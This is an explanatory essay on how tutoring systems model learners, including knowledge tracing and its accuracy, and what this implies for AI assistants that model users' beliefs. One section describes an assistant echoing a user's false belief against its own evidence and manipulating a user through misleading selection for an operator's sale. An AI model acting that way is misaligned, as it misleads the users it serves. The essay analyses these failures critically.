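# Lessons from tutoring systems for assistants that model what users believe

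## What does it mean to model a learner or a user?

An intelligent tutoring system is a computer program that sets a student problems, responds to the student's work and adapts its teaching to an estimate of what the student knows. Researchers have built these systems since the late 1960s. They call the estimate, which the system stores and regularly updates, a learner model or student model. AI assistants built on large language models now estimate things about their users too, such as their age, tastes and beliefs. An assistant has a user-belief model if it keeps its estimate of what the user believes separate from its own estimate of what is true. Tutoring researchers have spent decades measuring how accurate learner models are and what students gain from them, and their results may help predict how accurate and useful user-belief models will be.

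In *Benefits for Grounded Feedback over Correctness in a Fraction Addition Tutor*, Wiese, Patel and Koedinger (2016) describe a pupil who was asked to add 4/9 and 1/9 and entered 5/18. They found this answer in the logs of a tutor for fourth- and fifth-graders. The pupil had added the top numbers and the bottom numbers, as if a fraction were two separate whole numbers. This error is common. Wiese and colleagues cite earlier research in which this strategy led to errors on 34% of the fraction addition and subtraction problems that sixth- and eighth-graders attempted. Gabriel, Coché and colleagues (2013), in *A componential view of children's difficulties in learning fractions*, relate such errors to "whole number bias", the habit of applying rules for whole numbers to fractions. The habit is hard to break because children learn whole numbers long before fractions.

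*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how assistants handle requests that rest on false beliefs, opens with a user whose Python program stops with the error "ModuleNotFoundError" and who asks an assistant to reinstall the missing package. The package is already on the machine, but in a different Python environment (a separate set of installed software) from the one that runs the program. If the assistant follows the request literally, it repeats the installation, which leaves the error in place and may strengthen the user's false belief that the package is missing. If it works out what the user believes and checks that belief against the machine, it can switch to the right environment.

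### The parts of a tutoring system

Most descriptions of tutoring systems divide them into four parts. *A Review of Student Models Used in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Pavlik, Brawner and colleagues, 2013) defines them as follows. The domain model contains the skills, knowledge and strategies of the subject, and may also list the mistakes students tend to make. The learner model holds the student's current state, which the system infers from their performance. The teaching policy, which the review calls the "pedagogical model", uses both to choose what the system does next. The interface interprets what the student types, clicks or says and presents the response. *A Comprehensive Review of AI-based Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Zerkouk, Mihoubi and Chikhaoui, 2025) still describes the same four parts.

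In a fraction tutor, the domain model would include the rule for finding a common denominator, and the learner model would include an estimate of whether this pupil can apply it. The two models are separate, so an engineer can change one without changing the other. By default, a language-model assistant uses one network for both. When a user asks about Python, that network supplies the facts about the language, the guess about what the user thinks, and the wording of the reply.

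The teaching policy makes decisions on two timescales, which VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes as two loops. The outer loop runs once per task and chooses what the student should work on next. In its most elaborate common form, the system tracks each knowledge component (a single skill or fact) separately and might pick a problem that needs many components the student has mastered and just two they haven't. The inner loop runs once per step within a task. It may mark the step right or wrong, offer a hint about the next step, or explain the particular error. If an algebra student turns 2 + 3x = 20 into 5x = 20, a tutor that recognises the error can ask whether adding the 2 and the 3 was legitimate, while one that can only detect that the step is wrong can at most suggest a better step.

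An assistant works mostly in the inner loop, because its users bring their own tasks. Andes, a physics tutor that helped with homework, is the most similar system that VanLehn describes. Students chose their own problems from a menu, and Andes responded to each step. Findings about feedback on a step therefore transfer to assistants more directly than findings about choosing the next exercise. VanLehn also gives a practical limit on how detailed a learner model needs to be. If students make five different errors when expanding a product such as (2x + 1)(3y − 5), but instructors would respond to all five by reteaching the same method, then distinguishing the errors doesn't improve the tutor's feedback.

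### Missing knowledge and false beliefs

Two learner models of the same pupil can contain quite different information. In *Student Modelling*, an early survey of about twenty systems, VanLehn (1987) observed that designers often represent the student as an expert plus a list of differences. A difference can be a missing conception, which is something the expert knows that the student doesn't, or a misconception, which only the student holds.

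An overlay model records only missing conceptions. VanLehn compares it to a sheet of paper with holes punched in it, laid over the expert's knowledge so that only part of that knowledge shows through. Some versions weight each item to represent partial mastery. For the pupil who wrote 5/18, an overlay might contain a low score for "adding fractions". From that score, a tutor can predict that the pupil will probably get 1/2 + 1/3 wrong.

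A misconception model can predict which wrong answer a pupil will give. A pupil who adds tops and bottoms separately will answer 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3, and the tutor can point out that 2/5 is smaller than the 1/2 the pupil started with. In the 1980s such models usually relied on a "bug library", a catalogue of faulty rules that the designers had collected in advance. The library for Debuggy, a program that diagnosed errors in subtraction, contained 104 bugs and was compiled by analysing several thousand tests by hand. VanLehn calls assembling the library the biggest hurdle, and warns that a system with gaps in its library will try to explain an unlisted misconception with some combination of listed ones, and may misdiagnose the student completely. One alternative was to build bugs by combining conditions and actions. With P conditions and A actions, a program could represent roughly A × 2^P distinct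 bugs, though someone still had to supply the conditions and actions.

Another variant replaces the single diagnosis with probabilities. *Dimensions of Transparency in Open Learner Models* describes "facet-based" models, which grew out of a catalogue of common misconceptions in physics. For each topic, such a model stores a probability distribution over a set of conceptions and misconceptions instead of the mastery score an overlay would store. For fraction addition, it might give 0.7 to "adds tops and bottoms", 0.2 to the correct method and 0.1 to a careless slip.

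Only a misconception model comes close to a user-belief model. From a low mastery score for "Python environments", an assistant could infer that it should explain slowly, but not that this user thinks the package is missing. A user-belief model must also represent more than a misconception model does, including beliefs that nobody catalogued beforehand, true beliefs, and beliefs on which the assistant has no firm view. Most mastery-based tutors never had to represent these, so their successes are weaker evidence about user-belief models than the shared word "model" suggests.

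### Forms of user model in an assistant

The least visible form is in a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a conversation. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found a way to read and rewrite it in three open models of seven to eight billion parameters. They had each model answer multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation, covering 13 attributes such as gender, education and trust in AI. They then trained one small component to compress the model's internal state at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, and another to insert those numbers into a second copy of the same model. The second copy saw the question but not the conversation, so it could match the first copy's answers only by using the 128 numbers.

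In Llama-3.1-8B, steering through the compressed representation flipped 78% of the answers about a chosen attribute, compared with 21% for steering the raw activations and 13% for a random push of equal size. The control was imprecise, since answers about other attributes also flipped, at an average rate of 37%. In one example, lowering the user's inferred income from middle to low moved the model's travel recommendations toward cheaper options.

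Holmov and colleagues stress that this picture has no external ground truth. Their method recovers how the model represents the user, which may differ from who the user is. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), which presents a display of a chatbot's internal user model, gives an example. In its user study, the accuracy of the inferred age, gender and education rose steadily over the conversation for men but improved comparatively little for women, whose gender and education the chatbot often got wrong. These attributes are also mostly traits rather than beliefs. Knowing that a network has classified someone as a graduate doesn't tell us whether it also represents that person's belief that a package is missing.

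A memory profile, a condensed description of a user that an assistant stores and reuses in later conversations, is easier to inspect. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to build one from stored history, as readable text, structured attributes, or learned embeddings (lists of numbers that no person can read directly). In the paper, "user model" means only the user-specific information that the system brings into a decision, in any format. A stored preference that the system never retrieves is therefore not part of the user model, and even a retrieved one may not change the answer.

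Profiles condense the history they are based on, and they generalise from single events to preferences, constraints and routines. This is especially risky for beliefs, because a summary that shortens "the user thinks the package is missing" to "the package is missing" turns a belief into a fact for every later conversation. A profile can also be out of date, since the user may have found the package an hour after the profile recorded it as missing.

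The remaining form keeps beliefs as explicit hypotheses that the system can revise. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, provide a compact notation for it. At time $t$ the world is in state $E_t$. A user $u$ sees only part of it, the observation $O_t^u$, and updates an earlier belief accordingly:

$$B_t^u = \Gamma_R(B_{t-1}^u, O_t^u)$$

Here $\Gamma_R$ stands for an update under a set of rules, the most important being that only what the user could observe may change what the user believes. The user then acts on the belief and a goal $G^u$:

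$$A_t^u = \pi(G^u, B_t^u)$$

The action changes the world to $E_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats. In the package case, $E_t$ includes a package in the wrong environment, $O_t^u$ is the error message, $B_t^u$ is the belief that the package is missing, $G^u$ is a working program, and $A_t^u$ is the request to reinstall. The notation can also represent nested beliefs, such as what the user believes somebody else believes.

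Keeping $E_t$ and $B_t^u$ separate guards against what Qian and colleagues call perspective leakage, in which a model that knows the true state of the world answers as though the user knew it too. Their system, UserHarness, records the whole sequence of states, observations, beliefs and actions outside the model's free-form text, then rejects any answer that conflicts with that record. On five benchmarks of reasoning about other minds, it reached 95.94% average accuracy with Claude Opus. GPT-5.4 scored 72.61% when asked directly, 77.72% when asked to organise its reasoning under the same headings, and about 96% with UserHarness. However, these benchmarks are short stories that include what every character saw, whereas an assistant talking to a real person has to guess most of $O_t^u$.

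Gena (2026), in *Mind Modeling*, addresses that uncertainty by keeping several hypotheses alive at once. In Gena's example, an assistive robot makes a routine check on an elderly person, who hesitates and does not mention the day's medication. A conventional profile might record "low adherence". The proposed system would hold three explanations, each with its own confidence: the person believes they have already taken the medicine, the person is unsure or has forgotten, or the person is avoiding the subject. It would then ask a tentative question and revise the three in light of the reply. The update rule is

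$$m_{t+1} = U(m_t, E_t, s_t)$$

where $m_t$ is the current set of hypotheses, $s_t$ is the system's own internal state and $E_t$, unlike in UserHarness, means the evidence just perceived. Gena offers this as a conceptual framework and reports no test of it, so it shows what an explicit model could contain and leaves open whether one would work. The underlying idea is much older than language models. *A framework for learner modelling*, from the tutoring literature, already distinguished the system, the learner and the system's representation of the learner.

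### Echoing and manipulation

An assistant that knows what its user believes can misuse that knowledge in two ways. One is echoing, which AI researchers usually call sycophancy. The assistant gives a belief more support than the evidence warrants because the user holds it. In UserHarness's terms, this is leakage in the opposite direction, from $B_t^u$ into what the assistant presents as $E_t$. The assistant may give a wrong reply even when its own estimate is correct. For example, it may have seen the package in the other environment and still agree that the package must be missing.

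An assistant can agree with a user without echoing them. If the user pastes in a list of installed packages and the package isn't on it, the assistant should change its mind. A user's opinion can also be evidence, since people often know things about their own machines, bodies and jobs that an assistant cannot see. One way to tell warranted updating from echoing is to hold the evidence fixed and vary the opinion. The assistant should update equally on the same list of packages whether or not the user hoped to find the package there. Choosing examples and vocabulary to suit what the user already understands is not echoing either, because it doesn't change the content of the answer. VanLehn's 1987 survey lists such tailoring among the ordinary uses of a learner model.

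Manipulation means changing someone's beliefs or choices by exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning or by selecting information misleadingly. An assistant can influence a user through $O_t^u$ because it decides part of what the user observes. Suppose the assistant's operator sells cloud hosting, and the assistant infers that the user thinks the local installation is broken. It could describe only the cases in which such installations fail and then recommend the paid service, using only true sentences. An assistant that persuades openly may pursue the same sale, but it gives its reasons, mentions the free fix, discloses the operator's interest, and does not depend on the user failing to notice what it is doing. The boundary is blurred in practice because every answer leaves some information out. A selection is misleading if it predictably gives the user a less accurate picture than a fair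 summary of the same length would.

### Four differences between tutors and assistants

A tutor usually has an answer key. The language-model debugging tutor in *SocraticRepair* (Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang, 2026), for example, receives the correct program before it plans any questions. But even in tutoring, what counts as correct can depend on goals and values. VanLehn defines an incorrect step as one that conflicts with the tutor's instructional objectives. Instructors at two Air Force bases disagreed about which repairs the equipment tutor Sherlock should count as wrong, because they valued time and spare parts differently. Assistants face such disputes constantly. A package's location is easy to check, but many of the beliefs users bring to an assistant concern politics, relationships or forecasts, where the assistant may itself be wrong.

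Tutoring also starts from an agreed view of what the student should learn. The official programme that Gabriel and colleagues examined in French-speaking Belgium sets out what pupils must be able to do with fractions by the end of primary school. It gives no clear order for teaching these skills, and teachers relied on procedures more than it recommends. No comparable document lists which of an adult's beliefs an assistant should correct, and the adult has not consented to such a list.

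The student also came to be taught, or is at least in a class meant for teaching. SocraticRepair ends a session only when the student's code passes its tests and the student has demonstrated every objective in the plan. This makes sense for a learner, who may have fixed a bug by luck. The user with the missing package wants the program to run, and may reasonably prefer a one-line fix to a lesson on environments. Fixing the problem and correcting the user's belief are therefore separate goals for an assistant, and a user may want only the first.

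Finally, a tutor's students usually sit a test. Wiese and colleagues gave their pupils a 29-question test the day after the last tutoring session, so they could check whether the pupils still added denominators without the tutor. An assistant's operator typically sees the rest of the conversation and perhaps a rating. A user may be as pleased with a reply that repeats their own view as with an accurate correction, so nobody will learn what the user believes afterwards unless someone asks again later, without the assistant's help.

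## How does a tutoring system estimate what a learner knows?

A tutoring system has to infer what a student knows only from what the student enters. It can interpret a single step by looking for a rule that would have produced it, or estimate from a series of answers how likely it is that the student has learned a skill. The ACT Programming Tutor, which helped university students write short programs, did both. Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, call the first method "model tracing" and the second "knowledge tracing". Their tutor used model tracing to respond within an exercise and knowledge tracing to choose the next exercises.

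### Matching a step to a rule

Model tracing requires a program that can solve the exercises the way the designers expect students to solve them. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) describes tutors for geometry, algebra and the programming language Lisp in which this program consists of production rules, each pairing a condition with an action. A rule for adding fractions might be "if the denominators are equal, add the numerators and keep the denominator." The tutors also contain "buggy" rules, which reproduce known errors, such as adding two fractions by adding their numerators and adding their denominators.

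At each step, the tutor applies its rules to the current state of the exercise and compares the results with the student's entry. If a correct rule produces the entry, the tutor lets the student continue without comment. If a buggy rule produces it, the tutor can explain that particular error using the numbers in the current problem. The pupil's entry of 5/18 for 4/9 + 1/9 would match the buggy rule above. If no rule produces the entry, the tutor can detect only that the student has left every solution path in the system. The original Lisp tutor supplied the next step itself after two unrecognised errors or three errors of the same type.

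Several rules may produce the same entry, and the possible interpretations multiply with each step. The early tutors kept the number manageable by making students correct each error immediately and by asking them what they meant when an entry was ambiguous. In a sample session with the Lisp tutor, a student starts to define a variable in a program that needs two, and the student chooses the intended one from a menu, so the tutor doesn't have to infer it.

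The same session shows that an error may reveal little about what someone believes. Asked to build a list of numbers by counting down, the student sets the counter to start at 1, which would be correct in a program that counts up. The tutor redirects the student, who may have misread the instructions or prefer counting up, without believing anything false about Lisp. A match with a buggy rule is more informative, because the rule states a false generalisation. Even so, a pupil can enter 5/18 either out of haste or because they believe the method is correct.

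### Reproducing a student's errors

A system has to look at more than one answer to find out whether a student follows a faulty rule consistently. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) describe a boy who, whenever a column of an addition needed a carry, wrote down the carry digit and forgot the units digit. For much of a school year, his teacher thought his arithmetic errors were random. In one word problem, he correctly worked out that he had to add 2,975 and 1,828, but answered 3,191. The teacher saw only the answer and assumed that he had trouble with word problems as well.

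Brown and colleagues' program finds such rules by simulation. It represents a skill as a network of small procedures, which for subtraction include borrowing, borrowing from a zero and recalling a subtraction fact. Each procedure has a correct version and, on average, two or three faulty ones. The program swaps in a faulty version, works through the student's problems and checks whether its answers match the student's. It then tries the other faulty versions, alone and in combination. For example, the correct answer to 15,300 − 9,522 is 5,778, but a student who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger, whichever is on top, gets 14,222. Brown and colleagues list more than twenty wrong answers to this problem, each with a bug that would produce it.

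Inferring a bug from a student's answer is harder, because different bugs can produce the same answer. Brown and colleagues showed teachers this with a game called BUGGY, in which the computer plays a student with a hidden bug and the teachers set problems to find it. One team saw that the student answered 13 to 17 + 5. After trying 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, they decided that the student was adding the carry digit into the column just completed. That rule gives 13, 15 and 23 on the three problems, but so does adding up all the digits and ignoring the columns. The team discovered their mistake on 21 + 39, where their rule gives 51 but the simulated student answered 15. An assistant that guesses what a user believes faces the same difficulty, because further conversation supports its guess only if a rival guess would have led it to expect something different.

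By 1980, researchers had used BUGGY and its successor Debuggy to analyse the work of thousands of students. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) attribute a bug to a student only if it reproduces the student's answers to a whole test, digit for digit. This separates bugs from slips, which are unintended. They write that bugs seem to reflect mistaken beliefs about the skill, but their theory also allows for something weaker than a belief. A student who is missing part of a procedure reaches a step they cannot carry out and improvises a way past it. Someone who never learned to borrow gets stuck on 42 − 16, because 6 is larger than 2. They may swap the two digits and answer 34, write a zero in that column and answer 30, or stop. The catalogue lists these as three separate bugs, although all three can come from the same gap.

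A bug library can describe a student's procedure precisely without showing whether the student thinks the procedure is right. It also fails to diagnose about half of students, according to *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992).

*A Framework for Cognitive Diagnosis* separates faulty procedures from misconceptions, and proposes treating errors that come from misconceptions as violations of the subject's principles. Constraint-based modelling, which the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed in the early 1990s, builds a learner model out of such principles. Each constraint has a condition under which it applies and a condition that must then hold. For example, when a student adds two positive fractions, the answer must be larger than either of them. If one of the fractions is 4/9, the answer 5/18 violates this constraint because it is smaller. The designers don't have to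 collect errors in advance, and the tutor doesn't have to reconstruct the student's reasoning. But the model contains less about the student's beliefs. It records which principle an answer violates but not the reasoning that led to it, since any answer below 4/9 violates the same constraint.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing reduces each answer to right or wrong and uses the sequence to estimate whether the student has learned a given knowledge component. In Corbett and Anderson's tutor, the components were programming rules. The method assumes that a student has either learned a rule or not. It also assumes that the student may learn the rule at each opportunity to apply it, and never forgets it afterward.

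Each knowledge component has four parameters:

- **Initial knowledge**, $p_0$: the probability that the student has already learned the rule before first using it, for example from reading the textbook.
- **Learning**, $T$: the probability that a student who has not learned the rule does so at a given opportunity.
- **Slip**, $S$: the probability that a student who has learned the rule makes an error anyway.
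- **Guess**, $G$: the probability that a student who has not learned the rule answers correctly anyway.

Let $p$ be the current estimate that the student has learned the rule. After a right answer, Bayes' rule changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p(1-S)}{p(1-S) + (1-p)G}$$

and after a wrong answer to

$$p' = \frac{pS}{pS + (1-p)(1-G)}$$

In both formulas the top line is the probability that the student knows the rule and gives this answer. The bottom line adds the probability that the student does not know it and gives the same answer. The learning step then allows for the chance that the student learned something from the exercise:

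$$p_{\text{next}} = p' + (1-p')T$$

Suppose a pupil is learning to add fractions, with initial knowledge 0.3, learning 0.1, slip 0.1 and guess 0.2. The pupil gets the first problem right. The probability of knowing the rule and answering correctly is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability of not knowing it and guessing correctly is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The updated estimate is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, which raises the estimate to 0.69. The table continues the calculation for the answers right, wrong, right, right, right, and its last column repeats the calculation with a guess rate of 0.4.

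| Answer | Estimate before | After Bayes' rule | After learning step | Final estimate if guess = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Wrong | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Right | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Right | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The wrong answer almost exactly cancels the first right one. The odds that the pupil knows the rule are the probability that they do divided by the probability that they don't. A right answer multiplies these odds by $(1-S)/G$, which is 4.5 here, and a wrong answer divides them by $(1-G)/S$, which is 8. The learning step raises the odds enough to make up most of the difference.

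Tutors usually use a mastery threshold to turn the estimate into a decision. Corbett and Anderson set theirs at 0.95, and their tutor kept giving exercises until every rule in a section reached it. The pupil in the example passes only on the fifth answer. With a guess rate of 0.4, a right answer multiplies the odds by only 2.25, so the same five answers leave the estimate at 0.86. The pupil then needs two more right answers, which raise the estimate to 0.94 and then 0.98. The guess rate matters even more when students choose between two options, because half of blind guesses will be right. An assistant that takes "yes, I see" as a sign of understanding has a similar problem, since people who haven't understood often say the same.

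In Corbett and Anderson's study, 25 students worked through the first seven sections of a Lisp course, which contained 40 required exercises. The tutor set each student between 1 and 49 additional exercises, with an average of 23, to bring every rule up to the threshold. Corbett and Anderson had used data from an earlier group of students to estimate the four parameters separately for each of the 35 rules, but they applied the same values to every student. They suspected that this made the tutor overestimate weaker students and underestimate stronger ones. When they fitted the parameters separately for students who later did well and badly on a quiz, the estimate of average initial knowledge was 0.63 for the stronger group and 0.49 for the weaker one. The learning rates were closer, at 0.53 and 0.48.

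The scoring also involves choices that have little to do with Bayes' rule. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a teaching guide to the method, only the first attempt at each item counts, and systems usually treat a request for help as a wrong answer. Counting help requests as errors may be reasonable for deciding who needs more practice, but it is misleading as evidence about beliefs, because a student who asks for a hint may have no opinion about the answer.

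The estimate contains almost no information about what the pupil believes. Suppose a pupil with the parameters above gets the first three problems wrong. The estimate falls to 0.11 whether the pupil added the denominators every time, wrote random digits or asked for help on each problem. A user-belief model would have to treat these three cases quite differently.

A high estimate can mislead too. If every exercise so far has used equal denominators, a pupil who adds the numerators and copies the first denominator will get them all right and be rated as having mastered the skill, but will answer 2/2 to 1/2 + 1/3. Corbett and Anderson suspected a similar problem in their course. Students first practised list-building functions on simple, flat lists, where they could succeed with rules that don't work for lists nested inside other lists. The tutor could track whether students handled the symbols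 correctly in a given context, but Corbett and Anderson acknowledge that it could not directly track whether they understood what they were doing.

### Deep knowledge tracing

Bayesian knowledge tracing keeps a separate account for each skill, so success at adding fractions has no effect on the estimate for subtracting them. Deep knowledge tracing replaces these accounts with one neural network that reads the student's whole sequence of answers. Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025), in *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*, describe the standard version. After each answer, the network updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from which it predicts the next answer:

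$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad \hat{y}_{t+1} = \sigma(W h_t + b)$$

Here $x_t$ identifies the question and whether the student got it right, $h_t$ is the hidden state, and $\hat{y}_{t+1}$ contains the predicted probability of a right answer to each possible next question. The function $\sigma$ keeps each prediction between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $f$, $W$ and $b$ until the predictions fit the records of many past students. Nobody has to specify slip and guess rates, or assume that students never forget. If students who fail at common denominators tend to fail at subtracting fractions later, the network can learn the connection from the data. Some later versions use attention, which lets the network use particular past answers directly instead of compressing all of them into one running state.

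This flexibility makes the learner model harder to interpret. In the worked example, a teacher with a calculator can check why one wrong answer lowered the estimate from 0.69 to 0.30. In a deep model, the same drop would come from changes in many numbers, none of which stands for a particular skill. Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, count deep knowledge tracing among the methods that offer interpretable insights, because it can estimate mastery of every skill at every moment. Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, class it as a black box. A teacher can read a chart of predicted success for each skill and may find it useful, but the chart does not explain the predictions. It also contains no more about the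 student's beliefs than a chart from the Bayesian method, since both start from the same right and wrong marks.

### Tracing with a language model

A deep knowledge tracing network usually identifies a question by a number, and perhaps a topic label, so it has no information about what the question asks. Norris and colleagues add the wording by converting a student's history into one text that contains each past question, its answer options, its topic and the word "Correct" or "Incorrect". The text ends with a new question, and a language model predicts which of those two words comes next. They trained the one- and three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on data from Eedi, a mathematics platform where nearly 40,000 students had given about 1.9 million answers. Training scored the models only on predicting "Correct" or "Incorrect", so they learned to predict marks rather than to write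 plausible mathematics questions.

Reading the questions improved the predictions and lets the method handle questions that no student in the training data has answered. However, the method still does not identify what the student believes. One question in the data asks how many floors Asha has to go down from her office on level 7 to her car on level −2. A student who answers 5 has probably ignored the minus sign and subtracted 2 from 7. The history that Norris and colleagues give the model includes the available options but not the one the student chose, so this error appears only as "Incorrect".

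In a comparison by Hooshyar and colleagues, deep knowledge tracing did better than a language model. They argue more broadly that language models can't produce stable mastery estimates across skills, because they don't build or maintain an explicit, data-driven record of a student's knowledge over time. This is a fair description of a chatbot that reads a transcript and replies. The network may still represent something about the person, since Holmov and colleagues recovered user attributes from the activations of similar models. But such a chatbot lacks a record that is separate from the conversation, with a defined meaning and a known rule for updating it.

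### Describing the learner in plain language

Berthon and van der Schaar try to create such a record in ordinary prose. Their Language Bottleneck Models use two language models in sequence. An encoder reads a student's questions, answers and marks, and writes a short summary $\tilde{S}$ of what the student knows. A decoder then receives a new question $q$ and the summary, but not the history, and predicts whether the student will answer correctly:

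$$\tilde{S} = f(X), \qquad P(\text{correct}) = g(q, \tilde{S})$$

The decoder's only information about the student is the text summary, which a teacher can read and edit. In one test, Berthon and van der Schaar removed all questions on one type of arithmetic from the history. Adding a single sentence about that type to the summary then raised prediction accuracy from about 75% to 79%. Unlike knowledge tracing, the method assumes that the student's knowledge stays constant during the period the summary describes, so they restricted their real data to short, uninterrupted sessions.

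To test whether the summaries identify misconceptions accurately, Berthon and van der Schaar simulated 2,000 students with known skills and misconceptions answering arithmetic questions. One simulated student had mastered everything except division, but forgot to carry in addition and failed at negative numbers and at any operation involving 6. A conventional neural network gave this student scores of 0.59 for addition, 0.53 for subtraction, 0.76 for multiplication and 0.23 for division. The summary was more specific than these scores and identified trouble with negative results and with multiplying by 6. However, it also wrongly included multiplying by 7, described subtraction in general as a weakness and omitted the forgotten carries.

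These errors arise partly because Berthon and van der Schaar reward the encoder according to how well the decoder predicts the student's marks on 20 further questions. The summary "Often fails when multiplying by 6" may receive as high a reward as a correct explanation of why the student fails. With training, the summaries described the simulated students' skills more accurately but did not identify misconceptions significantly better.

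In a separate experiment, Berthon and van der Schaar rewarded the encoder for including the word "misconception". The share of summaries that contained it rose from under 80% to over 95%, but the reward did not depend on whether the student had the misconception. A summary they print for a real student on Eedi mostly lists topics the student does well or badly on, such as multiplying two decimals. It is closer to an overlay model written in sentences than to an account of what the student believes. Rewarding correct diagnoses instead would require knowing which misconceptions each student holds. They had that information only for the simulated students, whose misconceptions they had assigned.

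## How accurate are learner models?

A learner model can be right about one aspect of a pupil's knowledge and wrong about another. For the pupil who entered 5/18 for 4/9 + 1/9, a model might predict a wrong answer to the next addition, estimate that the pupil has not learned to add fractions, or infer that the pupil believes denominators should be added. The pupil's next answer will show within a minute whether the prediction was right. Checking the estimate takes a separate test, and checking the belief means finding out why the pupil wrote 5/18. Most published accuracy figures measure predictions of the next answer, which are the easiest of the three to check and the least informative about a user-belief model.

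### Predicting the next answer

Researchers usually score learner models by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Because students slip and guess, even a perfect learner model would score below 1. Suppose half of a class has learned a rule, with the slip rate of 0.1 and guess rate of 0.2 from the earlier worked example. If all the questions are equally hard, a model that correctly identified which students had learned the rule would score only about 0.85.

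Piech and colleagues introduced deep knowledge tracing in 2015. On data from ASSISTments, an online tutor for school mathematics, they reported an AUC of 0.86, 25% above the best earlier figure. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) investigated where the advantage came from in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* Piech and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.67 for Bayesian knowledge tracing on these data, but Khajah and colleagues got 0.73 from the same method. They suspected that the original comparison had scored the two methods differently. A researcher can compute an AUC for each skill and average the results, or pool all the predictions and compute a single AUC. Pooling tends to give a higher score because it rewards a model for predicting that students do better on easy skills than on hard ones, which takes no knowledge of any particular student.

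Khajah and colleagues then added forgetting to the Bayesian model, as a probability that a student moves from "learned" back to "not learned". This gave recent answers more weight and raised the score to 0.83. The scoring difference and the lack of forgetting together explained about four-fifths of the gap Piech and colleagues had reported. Across four data sets, one of them simulated, a Bayesian model with forgetting, individual ability and automatic grouping of exercises into skills did as well on average as the deep network.

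The original data, a public ASSISTments file, also contained duplicate rows, as Gervet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) recount in *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?*. Duplicates can inflate the score of a model that reads answers in order, because it can predict a repeated row by copying the previous one. Deep knowledge tracing scored 0.76 when Gervet and colleagues ran it on ASSISTments data from the same school year.

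They tested the deep network on nine data sets, where it scored between 0.73 and 0.83. The main alternative was logistic regression, here a formula that combines a student's ability, the question's difficulty and counts of the student's past right and wrong answers. The network scored higher on five data sets and the formula on four. The network did better on large data sets and where students worked through the material in a fixed order. The formula did better on small data sets and where each student had given thousands of answers. Other simple methods have also matched or outperformed neural networks. *Back to the Basics* (2016) reports that extensions of item response theory, which at its simplest gives each student one ability and each question one difficulty, outperformed neural networks. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a method based on decision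 trees scored 0.786 and 0.777 on two data sets, about the same as published deep models.

Plain Bayesian knowledge tracing is usually the least accurate method in comparisons. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) compares six methods on four data sets. The table gives the AUC for three of the methods, including performance factors analysis, a simple form of logistic regression.

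| Data set | Bayesian knowledge tracing | Performance factors analysis | Deep knowledge tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| EdNet | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| DBE-KT22 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Junyi Academy | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Two of the Bayesian scores are barely better than guessing, and all four are well below the 0.73 that Khajah and colleagues obtained. Scores evidently depend a good deal on the data and on how researchers fit and evaluate the method, so a single accuracy figure for Bayesian knowledge tracing would mean little.

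Much of the deep models' lead comes when a student starts a new skill. In *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026), deep knowledge tracing scored 0.635 on students' first attempt at a skill, against 0.482 for the Bayesian method. After the second attempt, the methods performed much more alike. The Bayesian method has no answers to use at a first attempt, while the deep network can draw on the student's other skills. Assistants are nearly always at this early stage. A user may ask about Python environments once and never mention them again, so an assistant would have to infer most of its model of that user from other topics, and even the deep models are not much better than guessing when they do this.

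A good AUC also doesn't guarantee that the predicted probabilities are right. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model could underestimate every student by the same amount without lowering its score. A tutor that moves students on at a predicted probability of 0.95 would then hold many of them back. Gervet and colleagues found that on the 2009–2010 ASSISTments data, both the deep network and logistic regression severely overestimated students on questions that few answered correctly, and underestimated them on questions that most got right. On their large data set from the Chinese tutoring company Squirrel AI, both models were close to perfectly calibrated, meaning that the predicted probabilities matched how often students answered correctly.

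Models with similar AUCs can still lead a tutor to different decisions. In *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, such models produced quite different distributions of scores, so the same threshold let different shares of students advance.

### Language models as knowledge tracers

Language models can read the questions, which might help them predict better than these methods, but results so far are mixed. Those results come from models much weaker than the best available in late 2026.

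Hooshyar and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, on ASSISTments data. It scored 0.69 without special training and 0.77 after further training (fine-tuning) on student records. Deep knowledge tracing scored 0.83. The prompts given to the language model included a quiz number, the name of the skill and whether the student was right, but not the text of the questions.

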